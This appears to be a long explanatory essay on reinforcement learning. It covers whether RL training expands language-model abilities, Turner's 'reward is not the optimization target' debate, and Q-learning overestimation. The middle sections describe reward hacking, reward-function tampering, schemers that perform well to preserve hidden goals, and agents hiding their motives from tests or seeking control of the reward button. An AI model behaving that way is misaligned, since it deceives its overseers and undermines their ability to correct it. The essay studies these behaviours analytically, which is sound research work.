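Yue and colleagues started a debate about whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model to solve problems that the *base model*, the model before this training, could not. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that a softmax gives every token, and therefore every finite answer, a positive probability. A correct answer is never absent from the base model's distribution, but it may be too rare to turn up in a limited number of samples, so the question only makes sense for a given sampling budget.

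The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem is correct with probability $s$, the chance that at least one of $k$ is correct is $1 - (1-s)^k$. For $s = 0.001$, this is about 23% with 256 answers but only 0.8% with the eight answers of a typical GRPO group. A problem can therefore count as solvable for the base model but rarely produce an update.

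Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better with one try, while base models caught up and overtook them as $k$ grew. The pattern held for mathematics, code and problems with images. Training a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 mathematics problems changed its scores as follows:

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
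|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Another trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. Lucky guesses could inflate such counts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one chain of reasoning was sound. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, raised scores at every $k$.

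Missing rewards can explain why pass@256 didn't rise, but not why it fell. Wu and colleagues prove that an idealized update, which multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor, can't lower pass@k. The drop must come from differences between real training and this ideal. For example, real training samples only a few answers per problem and uses the same weights for all problems.

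*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) used arithmetic problems with several families of valid solutions to trace part of the loss to how solutions begin. Training mostly lowered the probability of the token that begins an alternative solution. After 275 steps of PPO, the model completed a solution from a designated family in 1.8% of its free attempts, but in 21.2% when the researchers wrote the opening. The model could still carry out the alternative solution but rarely started it, so it could rarely be rewarded for it.

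### Longer training and newer tests

The main early reply to Yue and colleagues was that they hadn't trained for long enough. ProRL, a recipe for prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adds measures to keep the model's answers varied. Its developers reported that the trained model solved problems the base model failed even with extensive sampling. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, then compared the two models question by question, mostly sampling thousands of answers to each. The later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never did, but failed 175 that the base model had solved.

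ProRL's advantage over its base model varied by task. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL raised accuracy on a single try from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every question within 2,048 tries. On a leg-counting task, ProRL did better than the base model with one try (28% against 4%) but worse with 1,024 (30% against 40%). On a few other puzzles, it kept its lead up to the largest number of tries tested. Even these gains depend on the number of tries, because a question with no correct answer in 8,192 tries could still have a success rate of about 1 in 2,700.

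Some studies from 2026 also suggest that reward mostly selects among things the model can already do. Du and colleagues studied 29 school mathematics problems for which a small Qwen model's most likely answer was wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when they sampled it 64 times per problem. *Select and Improve* (2026) controlled which strategies the model had before reward training. Models taught to reason only forwards stopped improving at about 60% accuracy, and those taught to reason only backwards stopped at about 50%. A model taught both did better by learning when to use each.

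In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations to reach problems that ordinary training misses. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model solved only after many tries or failed to solve in 256, trained it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran GRPO. Average pass@256 across five models rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. The main comparison has no model trained only on the demonstrations, so it can't separate their effect from that of reward.

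The strongest evidence that reward alone can take a model beyond what it could do after pretraining comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained a small network on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". The network then had to reduce a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens, and got a reward only if it ended at the right letter in the right format. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens. The pretrained network solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 tries each, but after GRPO it could solve such problems within 16 tries.

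The network did so by combining steps, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a". These shortcuts were absent from the pretraining data and overtook single steps only after about 12,500 training iterations. This result is compatible with the support argument, which applies to each update separately. Most training problems were short enough to solve one rule at a time, so the network could earn reward on them from the start. Shortcuts found in those runs presumably became more common and then let the network solve longer problems. A series of updates can thus make an initially unreachable reward reachable, even though each update uses only rewards the network has received.

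Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. With 16 tries per circuit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four difficulty levels. Its starting version could solve almost none of these with 1,024 tries. On 7 of 9 circuits, the trained model also correctly used a shortcut that training had never required. But these problems were hard because answer length was limited, and the one-step method would have been enough with more tokens. The results therefore show that training with reward can combine familiar steps into new, shorter procedures, but not that it can discover a step the model never had.

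Pretraining also determined whether the shortcuts emerged. When the pretraining data rarely contained several reductions in a row, the small network never reliably learned to combine them, even if single reductions were as common as in the data from which it did learn this.

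## The argument that reward shapes computations without becoming their goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reward strengthens what an agent was doing and thinking when it earned the reward, which usually doesn't include a wish for reward. His example is a person who gets pizza with friends. The taste triggers an update in the brain that makes several earlier thoughts and habits more likely to recur, such as noticing that the pizza shop is nearby and raising a slice to the mouth. If the person had also been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the update would have strengthened that thought too. Someone who often thought this way before eating could come to act for the sake of reward, but that is only one possible result of the updates.

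### From updates to goals

For the trash robot, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Reward changes the policy's weights by scaling an update that makes the robot's actions more likely in similar situations.
2. The update mostly builds on the computations that the network was using when it acted.
3. Early in training, these computations are about the task. They detect trash and move the gripper, but they don't track the button press or the number that the computer stores afterwards.
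4. Training therefore builds up computations that steer the robot towards trash in the can, and the network never has to represent reward for this to work.
5. If the robot later learns that pressing the button causes an update, it will judge that plan with the computations it already has. These favor trash in the can, so they give it no reason to press the button for the sake of the update.

Turner concludes that reward probably won't be the main thing a trained agent pursues, though he expects generally intelligent agents to have some weaker desires for it. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because people would be much less inclined to assume that a robot wants its cognition-updater. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that the robot might still want to control the reward button to stop anyone from changing its values, which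 would be a form of power-seeking rather than a desire for reward.

Turner defines a *reward optimizer* by its choices, as an agent that reliably prefers reward to the completed task. Such an agent doesn't need to represent reward explicitly or search for ways to get it. So researchers can't establish whether a network is a reward optimizer just by checking whether it contains a concept of reward.

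People are hard to classify under this definition. Turner guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. A reward optimizer would make the same choice if pleasure counts as reward, though Turner says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signals. But many people avoid addictive drugs that they expect to enjoy.

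The essay also claims that a reward function shouldn't be read as a statement of how good each outcome is. The bandit examples support this. Adding 100 to both arms' rewards doesn't change which arm is better, but without a baseline it makes the policy more likely to get stuck on the worse one. Turner's own example is reward shaping, where engineers reward intermediate steps to speed up learning, not because the steps are valuable in themselves. This claim could be true even if training did produce reward optimizers.

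### The corrections of 2022 and 2023

The original essay said that, in policy-gradient methods, reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner withdrew this claim in November 2022 because it isn't true in general. The essay now says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The one-unit robot is a counterexample to the original claim. Its first grab came from a random draw, so there was no trash-related computation to reinforce, yet the update created one.

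This correction weakened the argument more than its wording suggests. Turner had written that agents which don't think about reward before they get it *will not* become reward optimizers, because training would have no reward-related computations to reinforce. This doesn't follow if an update can also create computations. In the revised text, an update could connect a prediction that pizza will be rewarding with the movements for eating it, but this is only one possible result. Turner still thinks the most direct route to a reward optimizer starts from an agent that already makes some decisions for the sake of reward. The argument is now about what is likely, and evidence that reward training mostly makes existing behavior in language models more common fits this weaker version fairly well.

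In September 2023, Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. He had originally written that its main lessons probably apply more widely, though the choice of algorithm might affect whether reward becomes the agent's goal. Steven Byrnes had objected in the comments that reinforcement learning covers too many kinds of agents for a claim about all of them. The restriction matters because the inference from updates to goals depends on how reward enters training, so methods that pick actions by their predicted return need a separate argument.

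### Earlier and parallel versions

K. Eric Drexler made a similar point in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. In current practice, he wrote, rewards serve "not as sources of value to agents, but as signals that guide training". He also distinguished the developers, who choose and change the training setup, from the reinforcement learning system, which provides rewards, and the agent, which the training produces.

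The same year, Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that a trained network may pursue an objective of its own, which can differ from the one used to train it. They called the training objective the "base objective" and the network's own the "mesa-objective". In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Hubinger replied to Turner that the 2019 paper is extremely explicit that nobody knows how to get an agent that actually optimizes a specified reward function. He thought that most serious alignment researchers already understood the distinction. Van Merwijk said that the paper entirely contained the essay's basic point. The paper's account of deception depends on that point, because it describes a network that understands how training works and behaves well so that training will preserve a goal that differs from the base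 objective.

Turner answered that calling reward an "objective" misleads people about what it does, while van Merwijk considered this a matter of terminology. They don't seem to disagree much about how the weights change. Turner does go further than the 2019 paper, which says that the network's goal might not be reward. He predicts that the goal probably won't be any kind of reward signal. He also reported that experienced researchers still made the mistake in conversation with him, and another researcher in the discussion said he often had to explain the point too.

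Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, said he had changed his mind in much the same way some years before. But he thought Turner had stated the conclusion far too strongly and overestimated how many people were confused. He recommended distinguishing what the training algorithm optimizes from what the trained policy optimizes. Ngo also objected that if agents are likely to value reward as a means to other things, that's some reason to think they could come to value it for its own sake, unless the two kinds of value arise in very different ways.

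Sam Ringer later described the idea in terms of selection. He compared training to asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding only from the ones that do, rather than to giving a dog a biscuit when it sits. Eventually there are dogs that sit on command, although no dog ever got a biscuit. The network starts each run with no memory of the last and is slightly different each time.

This helps explain some failures that look strange if we assume the agent is pursuing reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Training had favored every policy that ended up at the coin, including running to the right.

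The comparison with breeding has its own problem, which is that a breeder only needs to see which dogs sit, whereas a policy-gradient program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the chosen actions and then adjusts the current network slightly. A network that would earn a lot of reward may therefore be out of reach if every network on the way to it earns less. Ringer said that by "selection pressure" towards a network he meant that it would score highly, and that it was very much an open question whether training was likely to reach it. Much of the argument between Turner and his critics is about this question.

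### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano argues that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. He therefore usually expects gradient descent to select, over time, a system that aims at reward rather than the task. The two approaches get the same reward when they give the same result, and whenever their results differ, the one that aims at reward gets more of it by definition.

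Turner replies that selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent is rewarded exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal, and reaching red objects. It therefore doesn't favor an agent that wants reward over one that wants to reach red objects.

Both of these arguments are correct, but they assume different training data. We can see this by adding a switch to the trash robot. With probability $p = \sigma(z)$, the robot does what it expects the person to reward, and otherwise it puts the trash in the can. In most runs, both lead to the same action and a return of 1. In a share $\varepsilon$ of runs, though, the person can't see the can. Sweeping the trash under the rug then looks like cleaning and earns 1, while dropping it in the can goes unnoticed and earns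 0.

When the two choices agree, the switch has no effect on the return, so the average push on $z$ is zero, as it was for the irrelevant whistle. When they differ, the average push is $p(1-p) \times 1 + (1-p)(-p) \times 0 = p(1-p)$. With a step size of $\alpha$, the average change per run is therefore

$$\Delta z = \alpha\, \varepsilon\, p(1-p).$$

If $\alpha = 0.1$ and the logit follows this average, the robot will choose by expected reward half the time after the following number of runs:

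| Chance of choosing by expected reward at the start | Share of runs where reward and task differ | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | about 22,000 |
| 1% | 0.1% | about 1.1 million |
| 1 in a million | 5% | about 200 million |
| Any | 0% | No tendency to get there |

Turner's argument holds only in the bottom row's case, or something close to it, where reward matches the task in every run or the exceptions are so rare that they hardly matter before training ends. Christiano's argument requires exceptions that occur in training and that the network can predict. The network also has to choose by expected reward at least occasionally, or have some other path to doing so. Christiano thinks such exceptions are normal. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, gives the example of training on human feedback, where a model could almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the person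 will rate highest.

That seems right about human ratings and probably about many automatic checkers. But a real network has more than two options. The robot could also learn to put trash in the can except when the person is watching the rug, which earns as much reward in training as choosing by expected reward. Such an exception is another correlate of reward. If there are only a few kinds of exceptions, a network can learn them as separate habits. If there are hundreds, or every batch brings new ones, a network that predicts what will earn reward should do better than one with a long list of habits. So the variety of the exceptions probably matters as well as their number.

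Turner also concedes that if an agent trains on both mazes and sonnets, thinking about reward could be useful in both, while a habit that helps with mazes is reinforced only in mazes. But he adds that training selects just as strongly for solving the mazes and writing the sonnets, and that wanting reward is only one of the motives that could produce this behavior. Byrnes points out that other features of the training algorithm, such as *regularization* (which usually penalizes large weights), could also favor a policy that earns slightly less reward.

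### Can training find a policy that aims at reward?

Even if a model that chooses by expected reward would score best, training still has to produce one. Christiano thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who says it won't. He argues that when one model has a lower loss (a measure of error that training reduces) than another, that's a strong reason to expect gradient descent to learn it. He compares the question to GPT-3, an early large language model trained to predict text. If GPT-3 began with only associations between words, someone could equally have asked how gradient descent would ever lead it to think about their meaning.

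Turner's first answer is that GPT-3's training supplied the correct next word at every step, which gives the network far more direction than a reward does. He also argues that the update depends on what the network must compute to pick the right action. To leave a maze, it has to turn right when the exit is on the right but not when there's a wall there, so it has to compute something about exits and walls. It doesn't need to compute the value that the training computer will store. This explains well why the network would learn maze features first. It's less convincing once some exits earn reward and others don't, because the network then needs to tell them apart, and predicting reward is one way to do it.

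Matthew "Vaniver" Gray argued that if a network already contains a weight for how hard it tries to get reward, the gradient would obviously raise that weight. Turner doubted that such a weight would exist early on, and said that even if it did, the network's existing habits could mean that raising it would gain little. If a robot grabs every wrapper it sees out of habit, trying harder for reward won't make it grab more of them. The baseline examples partly support this, since a behavior that reliably earns the expected reward produces almost no further updates. But Turner's argument holds only while the habits earn about as much as aiming for reward would.

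Turner also uses evolution to show that selecting for something needn't produce an agent that pursues it. Evolution selected people for *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly how well they spread their genes through descendants and relatives, but people mostly pursue other things. Christiano replied that people do have a fairly strong desire for healthy, successful grandchildren and that further selection would make it stronger. He also thinks human brains have too much going on besides reinforcement learning for people to be good evidence about reward. The example is still enough to support Turner's point, but it doesn't show how often networks trained with reward fail to pursue what they were selected for.

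### Models that have read about reward

Turner's essay considers why, early in training, the robot wouldn't think "if putting trash away leads to reward, grab it" and have that thought reinforced. In 2022, he answered by asking why a robot in a blue room wouldn't think the same about the wall being blue. But this example offers little reassurance, because the one-unit robot's first update credited the wall as much as the trash and left out only the button, which was out of view. So a concept can stay out of the updates because the network isn't computing it, but not merely because it is irrelevant to the task.

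A pretrained language model can think about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, because it has read about reinforcement learning, graders and AI systems that cheat on their tests. In 2025, Turner added a note to his answer saying that he hadn't understood this effect of pretraining in 2022, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce such thoughts. He had noted in the original essay that he hadn't yet analyzed pretrained models.

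In a later essay, he withdrew the argument that depended on this. It had said that reward-seeking would have to begin early in training to become a system's main goal, and that systems at that stage don't know about reward. In terms of the robot's switch, pretraining might raise the starting chance of choosing by expected reward from one in a million to 1%, which would cut the number of runs needed from 200 million to about 22,000. (Nobody has measured these probabilities in a real model.)

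Turner now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he thought in 2022, partly for two reasons. Models may learn from stories about AI that smart AIs always try to get reward, and then behave that way themselves. Someone could also easily make a language model prioritize reward on purpose, perhaps just by telling it to. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer unless someone is trying to make one.

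Researchers usually call it *reward hacking* when a model does something like writing the expected answers to unit tests directly into its code. Turner says that the term covers two different things. He calls hardcoding the answers *specification gaming*, meaning an unintended way to satisfy the task as specified. *Reward optimization* means trying to raise the reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the highest possible number. Some readers thought that recent models had already proved Turner wrong because they often do things like hardcoding test answers, but his essay was about reward optimization, and he thinks that what people have observed so far is basically all specification gaming.

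Turner cites Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment that tried to lead a model step by step towards modifying its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. This is decent evidence that the model had no strong motivation to tamper with its reward. It's weaker evidence that the model wasn't pursuing reward at all, because an agent pursuing reward can often get it by doing what the grader scores highly. As he says, there's no reliable way to test for this milder kind of reward optimization. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" to mean doing well, or copying how AIs talk in its training data. It may also be pursuing reward as a means to something else.

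Turner has set out what would prove him wrong. A trained system would have to choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70% of the time across varied situations, after standard training and without instructions to maximize reward. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal. This last condition is stricter than his 2022 definition, under which an agent could be a reward optimizer without tampering with anything. A model that cheated on every test because it expected reward could therefore meet the 2022 definition without meeting the new criteria.

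### Several motives that fit the same training

The *behavioral selection model* treats wanting reward as one of several motives that training could produce. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, summarizes the model as a causal chain in which a motive leads to actions, the actions earn reward, and the reward changes the weights. The weights affect whether the company deploys this version of the AI, and so whether the motive keeps influencing its behavior. A motive is "fit" if the actions it produces tend to give it influence over the deployed AI.

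Three kinds of motives can score about equally well on this. *Fitness-seekers* want that influence itself or something just before it in the chain, such as reward. *Schemers* want something the influence would let them achieve later, so they try to be selected as a means to it. A *kludge* is a collection of motives from earlier in the chain, such as wanting trash in the can and avoiding scratched walls, which together happen to produce fit behavior.

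Suppose four trash robots with different motives perform equally well in training. The company then honestly offers each robot the highest reward for doing nothing, and the robots know that accepting would probably keep them from being deployed. Redwood Research calls this kind of offer an "honest test".

| Motive | Why it collects trash in training | What it does with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the current run | Collecting trash earns reward | Takes it, if it believes the offer |
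| Being deployed | Good results get it deployed | Refuses |
| A long-term goal, such as lasting power | Deployment would help with the goal | Refuses |
| A kludge of habits and smaller aims | The habits happen to earn reward | Depends on the habits |

These robots all earn the same reward in training, so which one emerges depends on other factors, such as which motive is simpler or easier for the network to learn. Redwood Research argues that a single goal that applies everywhere has an advantage, because every task can reinforce it. A schemer also has to reason that earning reward serves some other goal. Training never requires that step, so it may fade and leave a fitness-seeker. These arguments are plausible, but nobody has shown how strong the effects are in large models, and Redwood Research says it's far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all. Developers can make them less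 likely with *inoculation prompting*, which means openly asking for the reward-earning behavior during training. A model that just follows instructions then earns nearly as much reward as one whose goal is reward.

The behavioral selection model brings Turner's and Christiano's positions closer together. Turner's trash-loving robot is probably a kludge, or a schemer if it earns reward to protect its love of trash. Christiano's robot is a fitness-seeker. If reward and the task match perfectly in training, all of them can do equally well. Cases where the two diverge put a pure trash-collector at a disadvantage, but they don't eliminate a schemer or a kludge that has learned those exceptions.

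Even for fitness-seekers, reward is only one possible goal, because the update doesn't depend on reward alone. In GRPO, a correct answer gets more credit when more of the other answers in its group are wrong. If a model found a way for one answer to make the others in its group wrong, training would reinforce that answer more, even though its own reward was still 1. Redwood Research therefore lists agents that want *more reward than the other attempts* as another possibility. Clipping also limits how much a higher return can reinforce an action, so an agent that took big risks for very high returns could lose out to one that cared directly about being selected.

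The honest test would separate a reward-seeker from an agent that wants to be deployed, but only if the agent believes the offer. A reward-seeker that suspects a trick might refuse, fearing that the developers would step in before it got the reward. Repeatedly training against what such tests reveal may also produce an agent that hides its motive or wants to be selected more than it wants reward. A different test changes what the model believes about its grader, without making an offer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model on documents with opposite claims about what graders reward. They found that later checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run followed these claims more than earlier checkpoints did.

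## Q-learning and greedy action selection

Turner limits his argument to policy-gradient methods. A Q-learning agent uses *greedy* action selection, meaning it takes the action with the highest predicted return. This prediction directly affects every choice, so the claim that the agent maximizes reward is stronger for Q-learning than for REINFORCE.

### The update

The simplest version keeps a table with one estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. The training program repeats these steps:

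1. The robot takes an action $a$ in state $s$. Usually this is the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ the robot picks one at random, so that it keeps trying the others.
2. The program records the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
3. It forms a target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. If the run has ended, the target is just $r$.
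4. It moves the estimate towards the target by a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big]$$

The gap in brackets is a TD error that assumes the agent will take the best-looking action next.

Suppose the robot is in a corridor, three moves from a reward of 1. At each position it can go forward or turn back, and turning back ends the run with no reward. All estimates start at 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1$. The estimates for going forward change as follows:

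| Successful runs | First move | Second move | Third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first run, the first two moves bring no reward and lead to positions where every estimate is 0, so the estimates for those moves don't change. In the second run, the second move leads to a position with an estimate of 1, so the estimate for that move becomes $0.9 \times 1$. Value moves back one step per run, as it did in the value-iteration sweep. Unlike value iteration, Q-learning needs no model and updates only the actions the robot takes.

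REINFORCE would credit all three moves after the first success, with multipliers of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. But Q-learning can learn from runs that earn nothing. Suppose that after the first success, the robot repeats the first two moves, but someone switches it off before the third. The return is 0, so plain REINFORCE makes no update. Q-learning still raises the second move's estimate to 0.9, because its target is 0.9 times the 1 already stored for the third move.

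### Credit for accurate predictions

If we replace the table with a network, a weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ changes by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \alpha\, \delta\, x_i\, \frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial z_j},$$

where $\delta$ is the TD error. This has the same form as the REINFORCE formula, but the last factor measures influence on a prediction instead of on an action's probability. The update strengthens whatever makes the prediction more accurate, including for bad outcomes. If grabbing at a bare wall returns −1 and the network predicted −0.2, the update builds up computations that recognize bare walls and lower the prediction. If the network already predicted −1, nothing changes. And if it predicted −1 and the grab returned −0.5, the estimate for grabbing goes *up*, although the outcome was bad.

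These changes affect behavior only when they alter which prediction is highest. For example, the robot holding a wrapper might have an estimate of 0.9 for heading to the can and 0.5 for wandering off. If the second estimate rises to 0.8, a greedy robot behaves as before. If it rises to 0.91, the robot wanders off every time, even though the estimate for heading to the can hasn't changed.

Early luck can also determine which action a greedy agent keeps choosing. If two arms always give rewards of 10 and 11, and both estimates start at 0, an agent that tries the worse arm first will have estimates of 10 and 0. It will then pick the worse arm until a random action makes it try the other. Starting both estimates at 20 would avoid this, because the first arm's estimate would fall below 20 and the agent would switch to the other. REINFORCE without a baseline had a similar problem with these arms,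 but there the cause was that picking an arm raised the probability of picking it again.

Q-learning doesn't remove correlational credit either. Suppose the prediction for grabbing is a weighted sum of two inputs, trash in view and blue wall in view, which always appear together in training. Each grab returns 1. Both weights start at 0, rise equally and stop at 0.5, where the prediction is correct, whereas the REINFORCE weights in the earlier example could keep growing. But the prediction at a blue wall with no trash is now 0.5. If the robot's estimate for driving past is 0.2, it will grab at every such wall until the prediction falls below 0.2, which takes nine unrewarded grabs at a learning rate of 0.1.

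### Deep Q-networks

The best-known deep version is the *deep Q-network* (DQN), which learned to play many Atari video games at about human level. As van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, describe it, the network receives the last four frames of the screen and outputs one predicted return for each action. It has about 1.5 million weights. With $\theta$ for these weights, the update is

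$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big[\,y - Q(s,a;\theta)\,\big]\,\nabla Q(s,a;\theta), \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-).$$

The weights $\theta^-$ belong to the *target network*, an older copy of the network that the program refreshes every 10,000 steps. Without this copy, the same weights would be used to compute both the prediction and its target, so every update would also move the target. The program also stores past transitions and trains on random batches of them.

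The gradient in this formula covers only the prediction $Q(s,a;\theta)$. Even without a target network, the program treats $y$ as a constant, as it does when it trains a critic. Researchers call the result a *semi-gradient*. In the corridor after the first success, for example, the second move has an estimate of 0 and the third has 1, so the error for the second move is 0.9. The full gradient of the squared error would reduce this error by raising the second estimate and lowering the third, but the third is already correct, since the robot received that reward. The semi-gradient changes only the earlier estimate to fit the later one, apart from side effects through shared weights.

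DQN doesn't follow the gradient of its squared error or estimate the gradient of expected return. If the agent comes to earn more reward, it's because its predictions have become good enough to rank the actions well.

### The case for calling it reward maximization

Tabular Q-learning provably comes to rank actions correctly. Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* explains that Q-learning's estimates converge with probability 1 to the true values of the best policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions, rewards with limited variance, and $\gamma$ below 1. An agent that then takes the action with the highest estimate gets as much expected return as any policy could.

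A Q-network has to output a number that tracks future reward, or its training error stays high, so the step in Turner's argument where the network never has to represent reward doesn't apply to it. If pressing the reward button gives a reward of 100, a tabular Q-learner that meets the conditions of the proof will learn this and press the button. Turner was right to leave such methods out of his argument.

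The convergence proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often and to store its estimates in a table. No robot can meet the first condition, and agents that use neural networks don't meet the second. Even if both conditions held, the proof wouldn't show how long the estimates take to become useful. At any given time, the agent maximizes a stored estimate of return, which can differ from the actual return in several ways.

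### A reward that moves

Suppose the robot is at a junction between two corridors, each three moves long. In training, the left corridor gave a reward of 1 and the right one gave none, so the estimated value of the first move is 0.81 for left and 0 for right. If we then freeze the weights and move the reward to the end of the right corridor, the robot goes left, gets nothing, and goes left again on every later run, because the network doesn't receive reward as an input and no update changes its estimates.

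If training continues with $\alpha = 1$, the estimates fall to 0 in the order they rose, one per run. The first unrewarded run lowers the third estimate, the next lowers the second, and the third run lowers the estimate for the first move left. The robot then has no preference between the corridors. With a learning rate of 0.1, the left-hand estimates would shrink on every run but stay above 0, so a robot that never acted at random would keep going left indefinitely. To switch, the robot would have to find the right-hand reward through a random action, and the value of that reward would then have to pass back through the estimates to the junction.

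A person who heard that the reward had moved could change course, and so could an agent that plans with a model, if someone corrected the model. A standard greedy Q-learner has only its value estimates to change, and it must revise them one by one through experience.

This test shows only that predicted return can guide every action while actual reward has no effect. The first run is weak evidence of this, because even an agent that wanted only reward would go left if it couldn't know the reward had moved. The thousandth run is stronger evidence, since an agent that noticed the missing reward and cared about it would have tried the other corridor by then. The test doesn't distinguish greedy agents from policy-gradient agents, because a frozen REINFORCE policy would also go left a thousand times.

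### The highest of ten noisy estimates

Q-learning can also systematically overestimate an action's value, because its target uses the highest estimate among the next actions. Suppose a room offers ten actions, all worth exactly 0, and each estimate contains independent, normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. With two actions, that average would be about 0.56, and with a hundred, about 2.51. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the action of entering the ten-action room therefore gets an average target of about 1.4. The robot would tend to enter the room rather than collect a certain reward of 1, even though every action in the room is worth 0.

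Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this problem, now usually called *maximization bias*. They assumed errors spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. If all $n$ actions in the next state have the same true value, the target is then too high by an average of

$$\gamma\,\epsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

This matters most on long paths, because the true values of neighboring steps are close together. In a corridor of 60 moves, the first two moves differ in value by $\gamma^{59} - \gamma^{60}$, which is at most about 0.006 whatever the discount factor. With five actions, an $\epsilon$ of 0.0094 produces a bias of that size. The first move could then look better than the second, even though it is farther from the reward. Thrun and Schwartz concluded that Q-learning should be expected to fail in such cases.

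They also tested a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Success earned 1 and a collision earned −1. With their best-performing function approximator, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. One type of network often overestimated values by 10 or more, even though no return could exceed 1.

Van Hasselt's roulette experiment is an even clearer case. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away with nothing. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the best policy is to walk away. After 100,000 updates to each of the 171 actions, with $\gamma = 0.95$, Q-learning's estimates for the bets were all between $22.63 and $22.67. Learning rates that shrank more slowly brought them down to about $9.60, which is still far too high. An agent that picked the action with the highest estimate would keep gambling and losing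 for as long as it could play. Q-learning is proven to converge on this problem, but 100,000 updates per action were far too few to bring the estimates close to the true values.

Van Hasselt's remedy for this upward bias, *Double Q-learning*, keeps two tables of action values and trains them on separate experiences. One table picks the best next action and the other supplies its value, so an action overvalued by chance in the first table is not especially likely to be overvalued in the second. This removes the upward bias but can cause underestimates. In roulette, the estimates approached the right values much faster than Q-learning's. In a small grid world with very noisy rewards, Double Q-learning found clearly better policies, yet after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was hardly more accurate than Q-learning's. This is possible because good choices depend on the order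 of the estimates, which can be right even when the values are wrong.

Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN, which uses a deep network, overestimated its returns in all 49 Atari games they tested, even though the games have little randomness. On Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's scores fell as its estimates rose sharply. Their Double DQN uses the current network to select the next action and the target network to estimate that action's value. It raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. Overestimation isn't always harmful, since adding the same amount to every action's value leaves their ranking unchanged, and DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly inflated estimates.

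The target network is only an older copy of the current one, so the two tend to make the same mistakes. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two sets of predictions in one network, each trained on the other's values. This reduced overestimation in 42 games, improved play in 47, and raised the overall score by 31%. Two fully separate networks reduced the estimates further, often to below the true returns, but raised the overall score by only 23%. Overestimation is therefore one of several causes of bad choices, and reducing it further can make other parts of training worse.

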